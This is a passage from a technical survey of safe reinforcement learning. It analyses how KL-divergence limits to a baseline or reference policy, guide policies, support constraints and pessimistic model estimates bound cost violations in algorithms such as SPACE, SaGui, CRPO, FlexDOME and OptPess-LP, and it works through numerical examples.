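Once $J_D$ reaches 2 nats, the added term equals the greatest possible cost return for any discount factor. Yang and colleagues summed the divergence over each episode without discounting in their experiments, and the same threshold applies there. They started $h_D$, the limit on $J_D$, at values between 3 and 10, so it gave no useful bound on cost, even when the baseline was safe.

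Each update has three steps:

1. Maximise the estimated reward within a trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$, ignoring both limits.
2. Move to the closest policy whose estimated $J_D$ is at most $h_D$.
3. Move from there to the closest policy whose estimated cost return is at most $d$.

The first and third steps come from PCPO, an earlier projection method. The second and third steps both use the current policy's data to estimate a total for the new policy, as CPO does, but the second estimates total divergence instead of total cost.

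Because the cost step comes last, the cost limit should take priority when the two limits conflict. The working algorithm weakens this priority because, to save computation, it calculates both corrections from the policy that the reward step produces and then applies them together. Suppose the reward step leaves the estimated cost 0.2 over the limit, and moving towards an unsafe baseline adds another 0.1. Calculating the cost correction after that move would remove 0.3, but the algorithm's shortcut removes only 0.2, so the new policy is still 0.1 over the limit by the algorithm's own estimate.

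### What the widening rule guarantees

SPACE starts with a small $h_D$ and increases it whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before. The new value is

$$h_D^{k+1}=h_D^k+v\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)^2,$$

with $v=10$ in the implementation. If the limit is 5, a cost of 5.5 adds 2.5 to $h_D$ and a cost of 7 adds 40. The region never shrinks.

This rule makes sense for an unsafe baseline, since a learner held close to it may be unable to meet the cost limit. With a safe baseline, the rule works against safety because a rise in cost lets the learner move further from the baseline, and only the third step then pushes the cost back down.

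Under Lemma 4.1 in the SPACE paper, if $h_D$ grows by at least an amount of order $(J_C(\pi_k)-d)^2$, the region of policies within $h_D$ of the baseline will contain a policy that meets the cost limit and will reach the boundary where the cost return equals $d$. A single policy can then satisfy both the second and third steps. Reaching the boundary matters because the best feasible policy often uses the whole cost limit.

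The square comes from inverting CPO's bound. The bound limits how much the cost can change for a given KL divergence, so a given change in cost requires a minimum divergence that grows with the square of the change. The proof combines this with an identity that relates the KL divergences among three policies. But the inverted bound gives a minimum distance to a feasible policy, and proving the lemma requires a maximum. The argument therefore shows that $h_D$ must increase by some amount, but doesn't establish that the stated increase is sufficient.

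The nearest feasible policy can be much farther from the baseline than the minimum given by the bound above. Suppose the robot's baseline takes the shortcut 90% of the time and always leaves the unsafe zone at once. Its cost return is about 4.5, and the limit is 1.3. The bound implies that any feasible policy has a $J_D$ of at least 0.2 nats, but the nearest one has a $J_D$ of about 13 nats. If $h_D$ starts at 1, a single widening with $v=10$ raises it to about 102, which is more than enough, but one with $v=1$ raises it only to about 11. Repeated widening could raise it far enough, and Yang and colleagues report that the choice of $v$ made little difference in practice. If the baseline always took the shortcut, however, every feasible policy would be infinitely far from it, and no finite $h_D$ would be enough.

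Even when the region contains a feasible policy, the learner may run a different one, and the lemma does not bound that policy's cost. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the region may never grow enough to contain the optimal policy, and suggest running SPACE again with the learned policy as the new baseline. In a traffic task, they used a policy trained with PCPO as the baseline, and SPACE then earned more reward than PCPO and met the limit sooner. That comparison does not count the experience used to train the baseline.

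The paper's convergence result, Theorem 5.1, treats the problem as maximising a smooth function of the policy's parameters over two overlapping convex sets, one for the cost limit and one for the region around the baseline. For some choice of step sizes, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates to reach an $\epsilon$-first-order stationary point, where no move within both sets would improve the reward by more than $\epsilon$, judging by the gradient. Halving $\epsilon$ can therefore quadruple the number of updates.

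For a neural network, the parameters that satisfy a cost limit do not generally form a convex set, and SPACE keeps changing the other set, the policies near the baseline, as it trains. The theorem also implies that reward rises with every update, which cannot be true for a learner that must give up reward to get back within the limit. Most importantly for safety, the theorem bounds the number of updates but not the cost of the policies the learner runs during training.

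### Safe, unsafe and human baselines

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five kinds of task, with five seeds each. Two were the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO experiments. Two were traffic tasks, in which the agent controlled either the lights in a grid of roads or the autonomous vehicles at a merge. To represent fairness, the constraints in these tasks limited how long a light stayed red or how long human drivers had to drive slowly. The fifth task was a car-racing game in which the agent could brake at most five times.

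Some baselines had almost no cost, some were close to the cost limit, and some exceeded it. The car-racing baseline came from 20 minutes of play by a person who was told to stay in the lane but did not know about the braking limit. The resulting policy earned very little reward.

The comparison methods were PCPO without a baseline and versions of CPO and PCPO that penalised distance from the baseline with a fixed or decreasing weight. In the main comparison, SPACE was the only algorithm that met the cost limit in every task, and it was at least twice as fast as the others. On average, it earned 40% more reward with a tenth as many violations. In car racing, it had a third as many violations as PCPO by the time its reward reached 40. In the traffic-light task, it earned less reward than the alternatives, but they had not found policies within the cost limit.

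SPACE's advantage over fading penalties is less certain. In additional tests on the point-mass and ant tasks, the fading penalties matched SPACE or did slightly better on both reward and cost. Each update changes the penalty weight $\lambda$ to $\lambda^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. However, the paper gives a weight of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so as printed the penalty would never fade.

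SPACE's first policies are a weak point. The learner does not start from a copy of the baseline, because SPACE is meant to work even when the baseline's network is unavailable or has a different structure. In both point-mass tasks, the initial policy exceeded the cost limit, and a nearly cost-free baseline helped the learner get under the limit faster. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still violates the limit while it learns.

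A small starting region can also make training erratic. In car racing, the spread in reward between runs was six times larger when $h_D$ started at 1 than at 25, although average performance was similar. The suggested reason is that a learner far from the baseline has to move a long way to reach a small region, and the algorithm's linear approximations are inaccurate over that distance.

Yang and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate the baseline first and then to increase reward. It met the cost limit on three of the four point-mass and ant tasks but seldom improved its reward. They attribute the lack of improvement to imitation leaving the policy with too little randomness to discover better actions.

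### A safe guide that can take over

When the baseline is safe, a method can instead strengthen the pull towards it as costs rise. SaGui (for "safe guide"), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), does this when the learner is unsafe. It first trains a guide policy in a simulator or laboratory, where violations are acceptable. The guide learns from costs, without access to the later task's reward. An artificial reward for moving far at each step encourages it to explore widely while staying safe. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task.

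The guide's safety in the real task depends on three assumptions. First, the two tasks have the same actions. Second, the cost limit in the simulator is no higher than the real one. Third, the mapping from real states to simulator states merges two states only if, for every policy and every first action, the expected future cost is the same in both. Under these assumptions, any policy that is safe in the simulator is provably safe in the real task.

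In the proof, a guide is "safe" only if its expected cost is within the limit from every state and after every first action, which is stricter than the usual definition. The robot's cautious policy does not meet this definition, because its cost return is 0.9 from the aisle but 1.9 from the unsafe zone, which is above the limit of 1.3. For the proof to cover a guide that is safe only from its usual starting states, the two tasks would also have to start in matching states.

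The theorem covers the guide, not the student. To keep the student close, SaGui adds to its reward at each step

$$\omega\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

which on average subtracts $\omega$ times the KL divergence of the student from the guide. The weight $\omega$ equals the penalty that the underlying primal-dual algorithm puts on cost. That penalty rises while the student is over the limit and falls once it is within it, so the guide's influence fades as the student becomes safer.

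SaGui also uses a rule called control-switch to set which policy acts. The student begins each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and acts until the episode ends. Because some of the data comes from the guide, the algorithm weights each recorded step by the student's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. It keeps these weights within a fixed range so that a few steps cannot dominate training.

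Under the strict meaning of "safe", control-switch gives a guarantee that does not depend on KL divergence. An episode has no cost until the student's first unsafe step. The expected cost from that step on is the guide's Q-value for that state and action. If no such Q-value exceeds the limit, the episode's expected cost is within the limit whatever the student does.

A guide that is safe only when it acts from the initial state gives weaker protection. Suppose the robot's student takes the shortcut immediately and leaves the zone at the next step, after which the cautious guide takes over. The expected cost is $0.9\times1.81\approx1.63$, which exceeds the limit of 1.3 even though the guide alone would have a cost return of 0.9.

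Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks with ten seeds each. With control-switch, the policy that acted stayed safe throughout training. The only other method that stayed safe throughout, EGPO, had access to an expert policy already trained on the target task. CPO and the primal-dual algorithm, both learning from scratch, exceeded the limit at the start and never became safe in the hardest task. Training them beforehand in a simulator did not make them safer. A version of SaGui that gradually reduced the guide's share of the actions also did not stay safe in some tests.

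Further tests indicated that the takeover kept early training safe, while the KL term mainly helped the student learn faster. When the student always acted, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training, even with the KL term. Giving that term a fixed or steadily fading weight slowed learning but did not affect safety. When the guide always acted, data collection was safe, but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy.

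A guide trained only to act as randomly as possible was safe but explored a smaller area, and its student needed more experience to perform well. These comparisons leave out the experience used to train the guide. Yang and colleagues argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so its training would not have to be repeated for each one.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter goal of visiting no unsafe states during training. A separate behaviour policy $\pi_b$ collects all the data, and the learned policy does not act until training is over. The central assumption is that $\pi_b$ never leaves a given set of safe states. Lim and colleagues call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and allow a small probability of unsafe visits in practice.

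The assumption suggests a way to guarantee safety without a small KL divergence. The support of a policy in a state is the set of actions it takes there with positive probability. If a new policy takes only actions in the support of $\pi_b$ in each state, then $\pi_b$ can also produce any trajectory that the new policy can. If $\pi_b$ never reaches an unsafe state, neither does the new policy, however different the action probabilities are. With finitely many actions, it is enough that the KL divergence of the new policy from $\pi_b$ is finite in every state. This guarantee needs no safety margin and does not weaken as the horizon grows.

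Safe-Support Q-learning does not fully enforce this condition on the policy it learns. It replaces $\pi_b$ with a smoothed version, $\tilde\pi_b=(1-\eta)\pi_b+\eta/|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\eta$ is a small share of random choices. Smoothing keeps the KL divergence finite for every action, including the unsafe ones. The random choices never affect data collection, but they do affect what the algorithm learns. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the algorithm trains its Q-value towards

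$$r+\gamma\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,Q(s',a)-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi_b)[s']\Big\}
= r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_a\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is a soft maximum in which actions that $\pi_b$ rarely takes get less weight. It approaches the ordinary maximum over actions when $\lambda$ is small and the average Q-value under $\tilde\pi_b$ when $\lambda$ is large.

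The paper proves only two propositions. The first establishes the equality above. The second shows that the Q-values have a unique solution $Q^*_\lambda$ and that the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda}$. Neither bounds the probability that this policy reaches an unsafe state.

Whether the learned policy avoids untried actions can depend on how the task defines reward. Suppose a table of Q-values starts at zero and $\pi_b$ never takes one unsafe action, so that action's value stays at zero. If every step has a negative reward, the safe action may have a learned value of −5. With $\lambda=1$ and a smoothed probability of 1% for the unsafe action, the learned policy would choose that action 60% of the time, even though training was completely safe.

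The first test, FrozenLake, avoids this problem. The agent crosses a small grid with holes, and the only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, so an untried action with a value of zero looks unattractive. The method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning trained with the same behaviour policy. In the second test, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lim and colleagues counted angles beyond 9° as unsafe. The behaviour policy imitated a standard controller. With two discrete actions, the method reached the best possible performance, while most alternatives failed or were unstable.

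Among policies with the highest returns, those from Safe-Support Q-learning kept the pole closest to upright and had the lowest rate of unsafe episodes in almost all comparisons. Lim and colleagues report that violations were small when they occurred, which fits a method that discourages unsafe actions without ruling them out. All results are averages over five seeds. The safety measurements cover only the learned policies, so they do not test the assumption that the behaviour policy was safe while collecting data.

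### What a tight region excludes

Staying close to a safe policy can rule out much better ones. In CartPole with continuous forces and a behaviour policy learned from recorded data, Safe-Support Q-learning was overly conservative and performed poorly. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating the behaviour policy. Some alternatives did better because they could choose actions beyond those in the data.

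In the SPACE experiments, Yang and colleagues compared a fixed $h_D$ with one that could grow. The growing region gave 2.3 times as much reward on the ant version of Circle but made no difference to reward on the point-mass version of Gather. The harm from a tight region depends on how far the baseline is from a good policy, which is not known in advance.

The table shows the trade-off for the robot, with the cautious policy as the baseline. That policy has a cost return of 0.9, and the cost limit is 1.3. The table gives the highest reward a policy can earn while staying within both the region and the cost limit, and the highest cost return that the KL bound allows for any policy in the region.

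| Allowed $J_D$, in nats | Highest reward | Cost return allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 0.0032 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| 0.32 | 1.44 | 4.9 |

The second row shows the largest region in which the bound rules out a violation, but this region allows only about an eighth of the possible improvement in reward. The optimal policy first appears in the last row, where the region is a hundred times wider and the bound allows a cost return of up to nearly four times the limit.

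A support condition can be even more restrictive. If the robot's behaviour policy always goes round the unsafe zone, any policy limited to the same actions must also go round it and earns nothing, while the best policy within the cost limit earns 1.44.

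## Distance from the starting policy to the optimal policy as a measure of learning time

KL divergence also appears in proofs that a constrained learner eventually finds a good policy. These proofs use it to measure the distance from the learner's policy to the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and they show that updates shrink this distance while the learner performs badly. The starting distance therefore bounds how long learning takes. Even when it is small, though, the first policies can violate the constraint by a wide margin.

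### Why the divergence falls

The argument is simplest when the learner stores a separate probability for each action in each state and knows the exact Q-values of its current policy. Leave the cost limit aside for now and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,Q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_k(s)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $Z_k(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Actions with high Q-values gain probability at the expense of the others. This is the natural policy gradient update for a table of probabilities. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, describe it as a mirror-descent step: in each state, the new policy maximises the expected Q-value minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the old policy.

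Let $D_k$ be the divergence $D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k)$ averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. In a single state, the update lowers this divergence by

$$\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\,Q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\log Z_k(s).$$

The Q-values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, gives

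$$\log Z_k(s)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)\,Q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)+\frac{\alpha^2}{8(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Combining the two leaves the difference between the average Q-values of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_k$. The performance difference lemma converts that difference, averaged over the states of $\pi^*$, into a difference in total reward:

$$\alpha\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi_k)\big)\;\le\;D_k-D_{k+1}+\frac{\alpha^2}{8(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

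If the learner's reward is far below the optimum, the left-hand side is larger than the last term, so the divergence has to fall. But it can never fall below zero, so the learner cannot perform badly for long. Adding up $M$ updates cancels every divergence except the first and last, and the average shortfall in reward is at most

$$\frac{D_0}{\alpha M}+\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The best step size makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes $\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{D_0/(2M)}$. This is the basic bound with $D_0/M$ in place of $\bar D$. The number of updates needed to guarantee a given accuracy is therefore proportional to the starting divergence $D_0$.

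### Adding the cost limit

*A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding et al., 2024) uses an algorithm called CRPO that extends this argument to a cost limit. Before each update, CRPO checks whether the current policy's cost return is at most $d+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. If so, it updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it makes the same kind of update to reduce cost.

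The inequality for a cost update has $\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi^*))$ on the left. This term exceeds $\alpha\eta$, because CRPO makes a cost update only when $\pi_k$ is more than $\eta$ over the limit, and $\pi^*$ is within the limit. Each cost update therefore uses up at least $\alpha\eta$ of the starting divergence, apart from the small last term. If $\eta$ is twice the bound on the average shortfall above, CRPO must make some reward updates, and the policies it updates for reward fall short of the optimum by at most $\eta$ on average. CRPO returns one of those policies at random.

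In the version that Khattar and colleagues use, the expected shortfall in reward and the expected excess cost of the returned policy are both at most

$$\frac{2}{\alpha M}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)[s]\big]+\frac{4\,\alpha\,c_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Only the first term depends on the starting policy.

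### Random and safe starting policies

If the starting policy is uniform, its KL divergence to $\pi^*$ in each state is $\log|\mathcal A|$ minus the entropy of $\pi^*$. Because entropy is nonnegative, the divergence is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$, or 2.3 nats for ten actions, however little the learner knows about the task.

A safe reference policy can be much closer to the optimal policy than a uniform start is. For the warehouse robot, $D_0$ is 0.30 nats for a uniform start and 0.03 nats for the cautious policy, so starting from the cautious policy takes about a tenth as many updates for the same guarantee. But a safe policy can also be farther from the optimal policy. In the earlier example with ten actions, $D_0$ is 6.7 nats for the reference policy and 2.2 nats for a uniform start.

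When the reference policy assigns zero probability to an optimal action, $D_0$ is infinite and the algorithm can never learn to take that action. Each update multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

To avoid this, Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action at least some minimum probability $\varrho$, which limits $D_0$ to $\log(1/\varrho)$, or 4.6 nats when $\varrho=0.01$. The requirement can conflict with safety, because the starting policy must sometimes take dangerous actions. In the two-state chain from earlier, a policy that takes the bad action once in a thousand steps has a cost return of 9.

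### Learning a starting policy from earlier tasks

A learner that faces many related tasks can use the earlier ones to choose a better starting policy for the next. Khattar and colleagues do this by treating CRPO's bound as a loss. After each task, a second algorithm, the meta-learner, adjusts the starting policy and the step size to reduce that loss.

The benefit depends on how similar the tasks are. Let $D^{*2}$ be the smallest average KL divergence that any single starting policy can have to the optimal policies of all the tasks. If the learner is told each task's optimal policy afterwards, the average shortfall and the average excess cost over $T$ tasks are both at most of order

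$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}.$$

More tasks shrink the first term under the root but not the second. Suppose there are ten actions and two equally common tasks, and the best action is to turn left in one task and right in the other. The best shared start gives each turn a probability of one half (ignoring the small minimum for the other actions), so its divergence is 0.69 nats in either task. This is much less than the 2.3 nats for a uniform start, but adding more tasks cannot lower it further.

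In practice the meta-learner has only the imperfect policy that CRPO found in each task, and it has to estimate which states that policy visits. The term $\log T/T$ then becomes $1/\sqrt T$ plus the average estimation error, and that error does not vanish with more tasks unless learning within each task also improves.

The experiments compared learned starting policies with random ones, with the policy from a single earlier task, and with plain averages of earlier policies. They used four simulated environments: a small icy grid with holes, a two-link pendulum, a running robot and a humanoid. The learner encountered between 10 and 250 tasks before a test task, on which it trained for only a few rounds, such as eight rounds of five episodes on the grid. When tasks differed a lot, the learned start generally reached high reward and low violation sooner than the alternatives. Reusing one earlier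 policy gave high reward on the pendulum but violated both of its constraints. When tasks were very similar, reusing one policy did about as well as the learned start on the grid and the pendulum.

These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of KL divergence. Khattar and colleagues did not report how far the starting policies were from the optimal ones, and their method also adapted the step size.

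On the grid, the learned starting policy was an average of earlier policies, with each given more weight in the states it visited often. This weighted average also minimises the KL objective. But a policy can be close to every task's optimal policy and still be unsafe in each task. For example, if turning left is safe in one task but leads into a hole in the other, a starting policy that turns left half the time is dangerous in the second.

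*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) describes the framework's guarantees as averages over tasks, so a good result on one task can offset a bad result on another. According to the same paper, a later method by Xu and Zhu keeps the learner safe throughout its adaptation to a new task. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that this guarantee assumes the new task is known. They use a simulator to train a single policy that is safe in every task, and start learning from that policy. With high probability, every policy they then run on the new task stays within that task's constraint limit. The method requires that some policy is safe in every task with a margin, and it compares tasks rather than using the KL divergence between policies.

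### How much a closer start changes the bound

Suppose a problem has ten states and ten actions, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $c_{\max}=1$, and CRPO makes a million updates. The table compares a uniform start, where $D_0$ is at most $\log 10\approx2.3$, with a learned start, where $D_0$ is 0.1.

| Starting divergence | Step size | KL term | Other term | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | $3.4\times10^{-6}$, the best for 2.3 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.71 |
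| 0.1 | $3.4\times10^{-6}$, unchanged | 0.06 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | $7.1\times10^{-7}$, the best for 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The starting divergence falls by 96%, but the bound falls by only 48% if the step size stays the same. If the step size is re-chosen for the smaller divergence, the bound falls by 79%, a factor of about 4.8, which is the square root of the ratio between the two divergences. The learner cannot calculate the best step size in advance, because it depends on the distance to an unknown optimum. This is one reason Khattar and colleagues also learn the step size across tasks.

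The change in learning time is larger. No cost return in this problem can exceed 10, so the bound is vacuous until it falls below 10. With the best step size, that takes about 74,000 updates from the uniform starting policy and about 3,200 from the learned one.

These figures assume exact Q-values. When CRPO estimates the Q-values from data, the bound for a single constraint gains a term of about 0.6 after a million updates, which no starting policy can reduce. The bound is then 3.3 for the farther start and 1.2 for the closer one, so the closer start improves it by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4.8.

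### Faster convergence

CRPO's bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves the same rate for a primal-dual algorithm that updates its policy by natural policy gradient. That algorithm's rate does not depend on the number of states or actions, unlike the second term in the bound from Khattar and colleagues.

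A standard primal-dual method is unlikely to converge faster than $1/\sqrt M$. The best value the learner can achieve is a piecewise linear function of the penalty on cost, with corners where the segments meet, and gradient methods cannot in general beat that rate on such functions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues avoid this with the PMD-PD algorithm, whose shortfall and violation both shrink in proportion to $\log(M)/M$. At $M=10{,}000$ that is 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for $1/\sqrt M$, ignoring constants. PMD-PD holds the penalty on cost fixed for several policy updates, during which it also penalises KL divergence from the policy at the end of the previous round. Many algorithms penalise distance from a uniform policy instead, which leaves the final policy more random than it should be. PMD-PD's reference policy approaches $\pi^*$ along with the learner, so the algorithm can converge to the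 true optimum. It also uses a different rule for adjusting the penalty on cost.

The proof avoids two assumptions that Liu, Zhou and colleagues consider unsuitable for safety problems. One competing analysis requires the learner's starting states to cover every state, and another requires every policy to keep returning to all states. Neither assumption holds for an agent that must avoid dangerous states.

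However, the faster rate is of little use for predicting early learning, because the published comparison of rates applies only when the number of updates is larger than a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, among other quantities. A variant of PMD-PD returns policies with no constraint violation, but only after enough updates. Ding and colleagues add that algorithms with an inner and an outer loop, such as PMD-PD, often need more computation and are harder to tune.

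### What an average over updates leaves out

Ding and colleagues define constraint violation as the positive part of the excess over the limit, averaged across all updates before the positive part is taken. Suppose the average excess across 10,000 policies is 0.01. The first 20 policies could each be 5 over the limit if the rest were exactly at it. If the rest were 0.1 below the limit, about 215 policies could each be 5 over.

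CRPO's guarantee also omits early violations because it covers only the policies from which the algorithm makes reward updates. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a uniform policy and makes 10,000 updates. With the constants derived above, the best step size is 0.00016 and the tolerance is 0.78. The first policy has a cost return of 4.5, more than three times the limit of 1.3. CRPO then makes about 860 cost updates before the cost return falls to 2.08, the limit plus the tolerance. The guarantee covers none of the policies from which it makes these updates, although each would exceed the limit if the robot ran it in a real warehouse.

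Starting from the cautious policy avoids this period, since that policy's cost return is already 0.9. The smaller starting divergence $D_0$ also reduces the tolerance to 0.25. But the early policies are safe because the starting policy is safe and each update is small, not because $D_0$ is small. A uniform policy in another task could have the same $D_0$ and a cost return far above the limit.

### A safety margin that shrinks during learning

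Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, use a KL potential to bound the sum of positive violations. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, learns the environment as it goes and aims for a stricter limit than the real one. The gap between the two limits is a safety margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$ over episodes $t$. (This margin belongs to the learner's target and is separate from the margin $\xi$ of a reference policy.)

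FlexDOME also rewards randomness in the policy and discourages large penalties on cost, and both effects fade over time. These effects stop the policy and the penalties from oscillating and give each episode a single best pair of policy and penalties as its target. The potential $\Phi_t$ is the KL divergence of the target policy from the learner's policy, summed over the steps of an episode, plus half the squared distance between the target and current penalties.

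Each episode has $H$ steps, and no policy can exceed the limit by more than $H$. After an initial period, the violation in episode $t$ is at most

$$\max\!\Big(0,\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\frac{4H}{\Xi}\,\tau_t-\epsilon_t\Big),$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the margin, $\tau_t$ is the strength of the stabilising terms and $\Xi$ is the amount by which some unknown policy stays within the limit. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, as in the basic bound. Earlier analyses let the total margin offset the total error, which works only when violations can cancel. Zuo and colleagues instead choose a margin that shrinks no faster than any of the errors, so that it eventually covers them in every single episode.

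The sum of positive violations then stops growing with the number of episodes $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. In exchange, the total reward shortfall can grow as $T^{5/6}$. Some earlier algorithms achieve $\sqrt T$ for both totals, but their convergence guarantees cover only an average of the policies. Among earlier algorithms that guarantee convergence of the final policy, the violation total grew as $T^{0.93}$ for the algorithm of Müller and colleagues, and the best previous rate was $T^{6/7}$.

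A better starting policy would improve these rates very little. FlexDOME starts from a uniform policy. In its bound, the effect of the starting potential shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$ over $t$ episodes, while the effect of sampling error shrinks only as $t^{-1/6}$. After a million episodes, these factors are 0.001 and 0.1.

The constant total includes a very long initial period. The margin starts so large that there may be no policy that meets the stricter limit, so the proof assumes the worst possible violation, $H$, in every episode until the margin has shrunk enough. The experiments used 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. With these sizes and $\Xi=1$, the published formula for the margin implies that the initial period lasts more than $10^{30}$ episodes, so the theorem guarantees nothing about violations for any realistic amount of training.

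A second theorem shows that FlexDOME's last policy comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward, with no constraint violation, after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ episodes. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least 16 times as many episodes. This theorem uses a constant step size and margin chosen for the target accuracy, while the bound on total violation uses values that shrink over time, so the two guarantees apply to different settings of the algorithm.

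Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ in their experiments because the theoretical value was too cautious. The scaled margin no longer covers the errors the proof allows for, so the experiments test the method more than the theorem. Over five runs on randomly generated problems, FlexDOME kept violations near zero and its total violation levelled off. A standard primal-dual method and the previous best algorithm both oscillated, and their total violations kept growing. When the cost limit was known in advance, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the previous best algorithm. Without its stabilising terms, FlexDOME also oscillated severely.

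## Guarantees from a known safe policy without a KL assumption

Some algorithms use a known safe policy to keep every episode safe without requiring the learner to resemble it. They learn a model of the environment, estimate how wrong it could be, and run a new policy only if its cost would stay within the limit even under the largest plausible errors. The learner's policy is therefore limited by what its data can show to be safe, rather than by a bound on its KL divergence from the reference policy.

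### Waiting until the estimates are good enough

The algorithm OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, applies to problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, without discounting, so $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode. The agent knows a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and its cost return, which is below the limit $d$ by the margin $\xi$. It does not know the rewards, the costs or the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it follows five steps:

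1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities by averaging past observations.
2. For each state and action at each step of the episode, calculate an error allowance $\beta=\sqrt{Z/N}$. Here $N$ is the number of earlier visits (or 1 if there were none), and $Z$ grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes and of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
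3. Add $(1+HS)\beta$ to each estimated cost.
4. Calculate the cost return of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with these raised costs. If it is at least $d-\xi/2$, run $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again.
5. Otherwise, take all the policies whose cost return with the raised costs is at most $d$, and run the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

In the third step, the 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The $HS$ covers errors in predicting the next state, because each of the $S$ transition probabilities can be wrong by up to $\beta$ and the later costs add up to at most $H$.

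The proof compares a policy's estimated cost return $\hat J_C(\pi)$ with its true one. An identity similar to the performance difference lemma, but with two models instead of two policies, gives

$$\hat J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big((1+HS)\beta+(\hat c-c)+\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)(s')\,V_C^{\pi}(s')\Big)\Big].$$

The expectation is over trajectories of $\pi$ in the estimated model. Here $\hat c$ and $\hat P$ are the estimates of the true cost $c$ and transition probabilities $P$, and $V_C^\pi(s')$ is the true expected cost from the next state onward. If the error allowances hold, the second term is at least $-\beta$ and the third is at least $-HS\beta$, so the total cannot be negative. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy's estimate is at least its true cost in every episode, and any policy that passes the test is within the limit.

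This argument covers all policies at once and does not involve their distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first policies to pass the test are close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ anyway, because the agent has little data about anything else. Suppose the warehouse robot has ten-step episodes and no discounting. The cautious policy still has a cost return of 0.9, so with a limit of 1.3 its margin is 0.4. For a billion episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the test adds about 117 to the cost of an action the robot has never tried, although no episode can cost more than 9. Just after the opening phase, a new policy can raise the estimated cost return by only about 0.2, so it can take an untried action in at most about one episode in 600. The restriction loosens as the robot collects more data.

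### The price of a small margin

OptPess-LP repeats the reference policy for at most about $H^4S^3A/\xi^2$ episodes when $\xi\le1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constants matter, because with the published error allowances the ten-step robot would run its cautious policy for roughly 84 million episodes before trying anything else. Halving the margin to 0.2 would raise that to more than 330 million. With no margin, the reference never passes the test and the agent repeats it forever.

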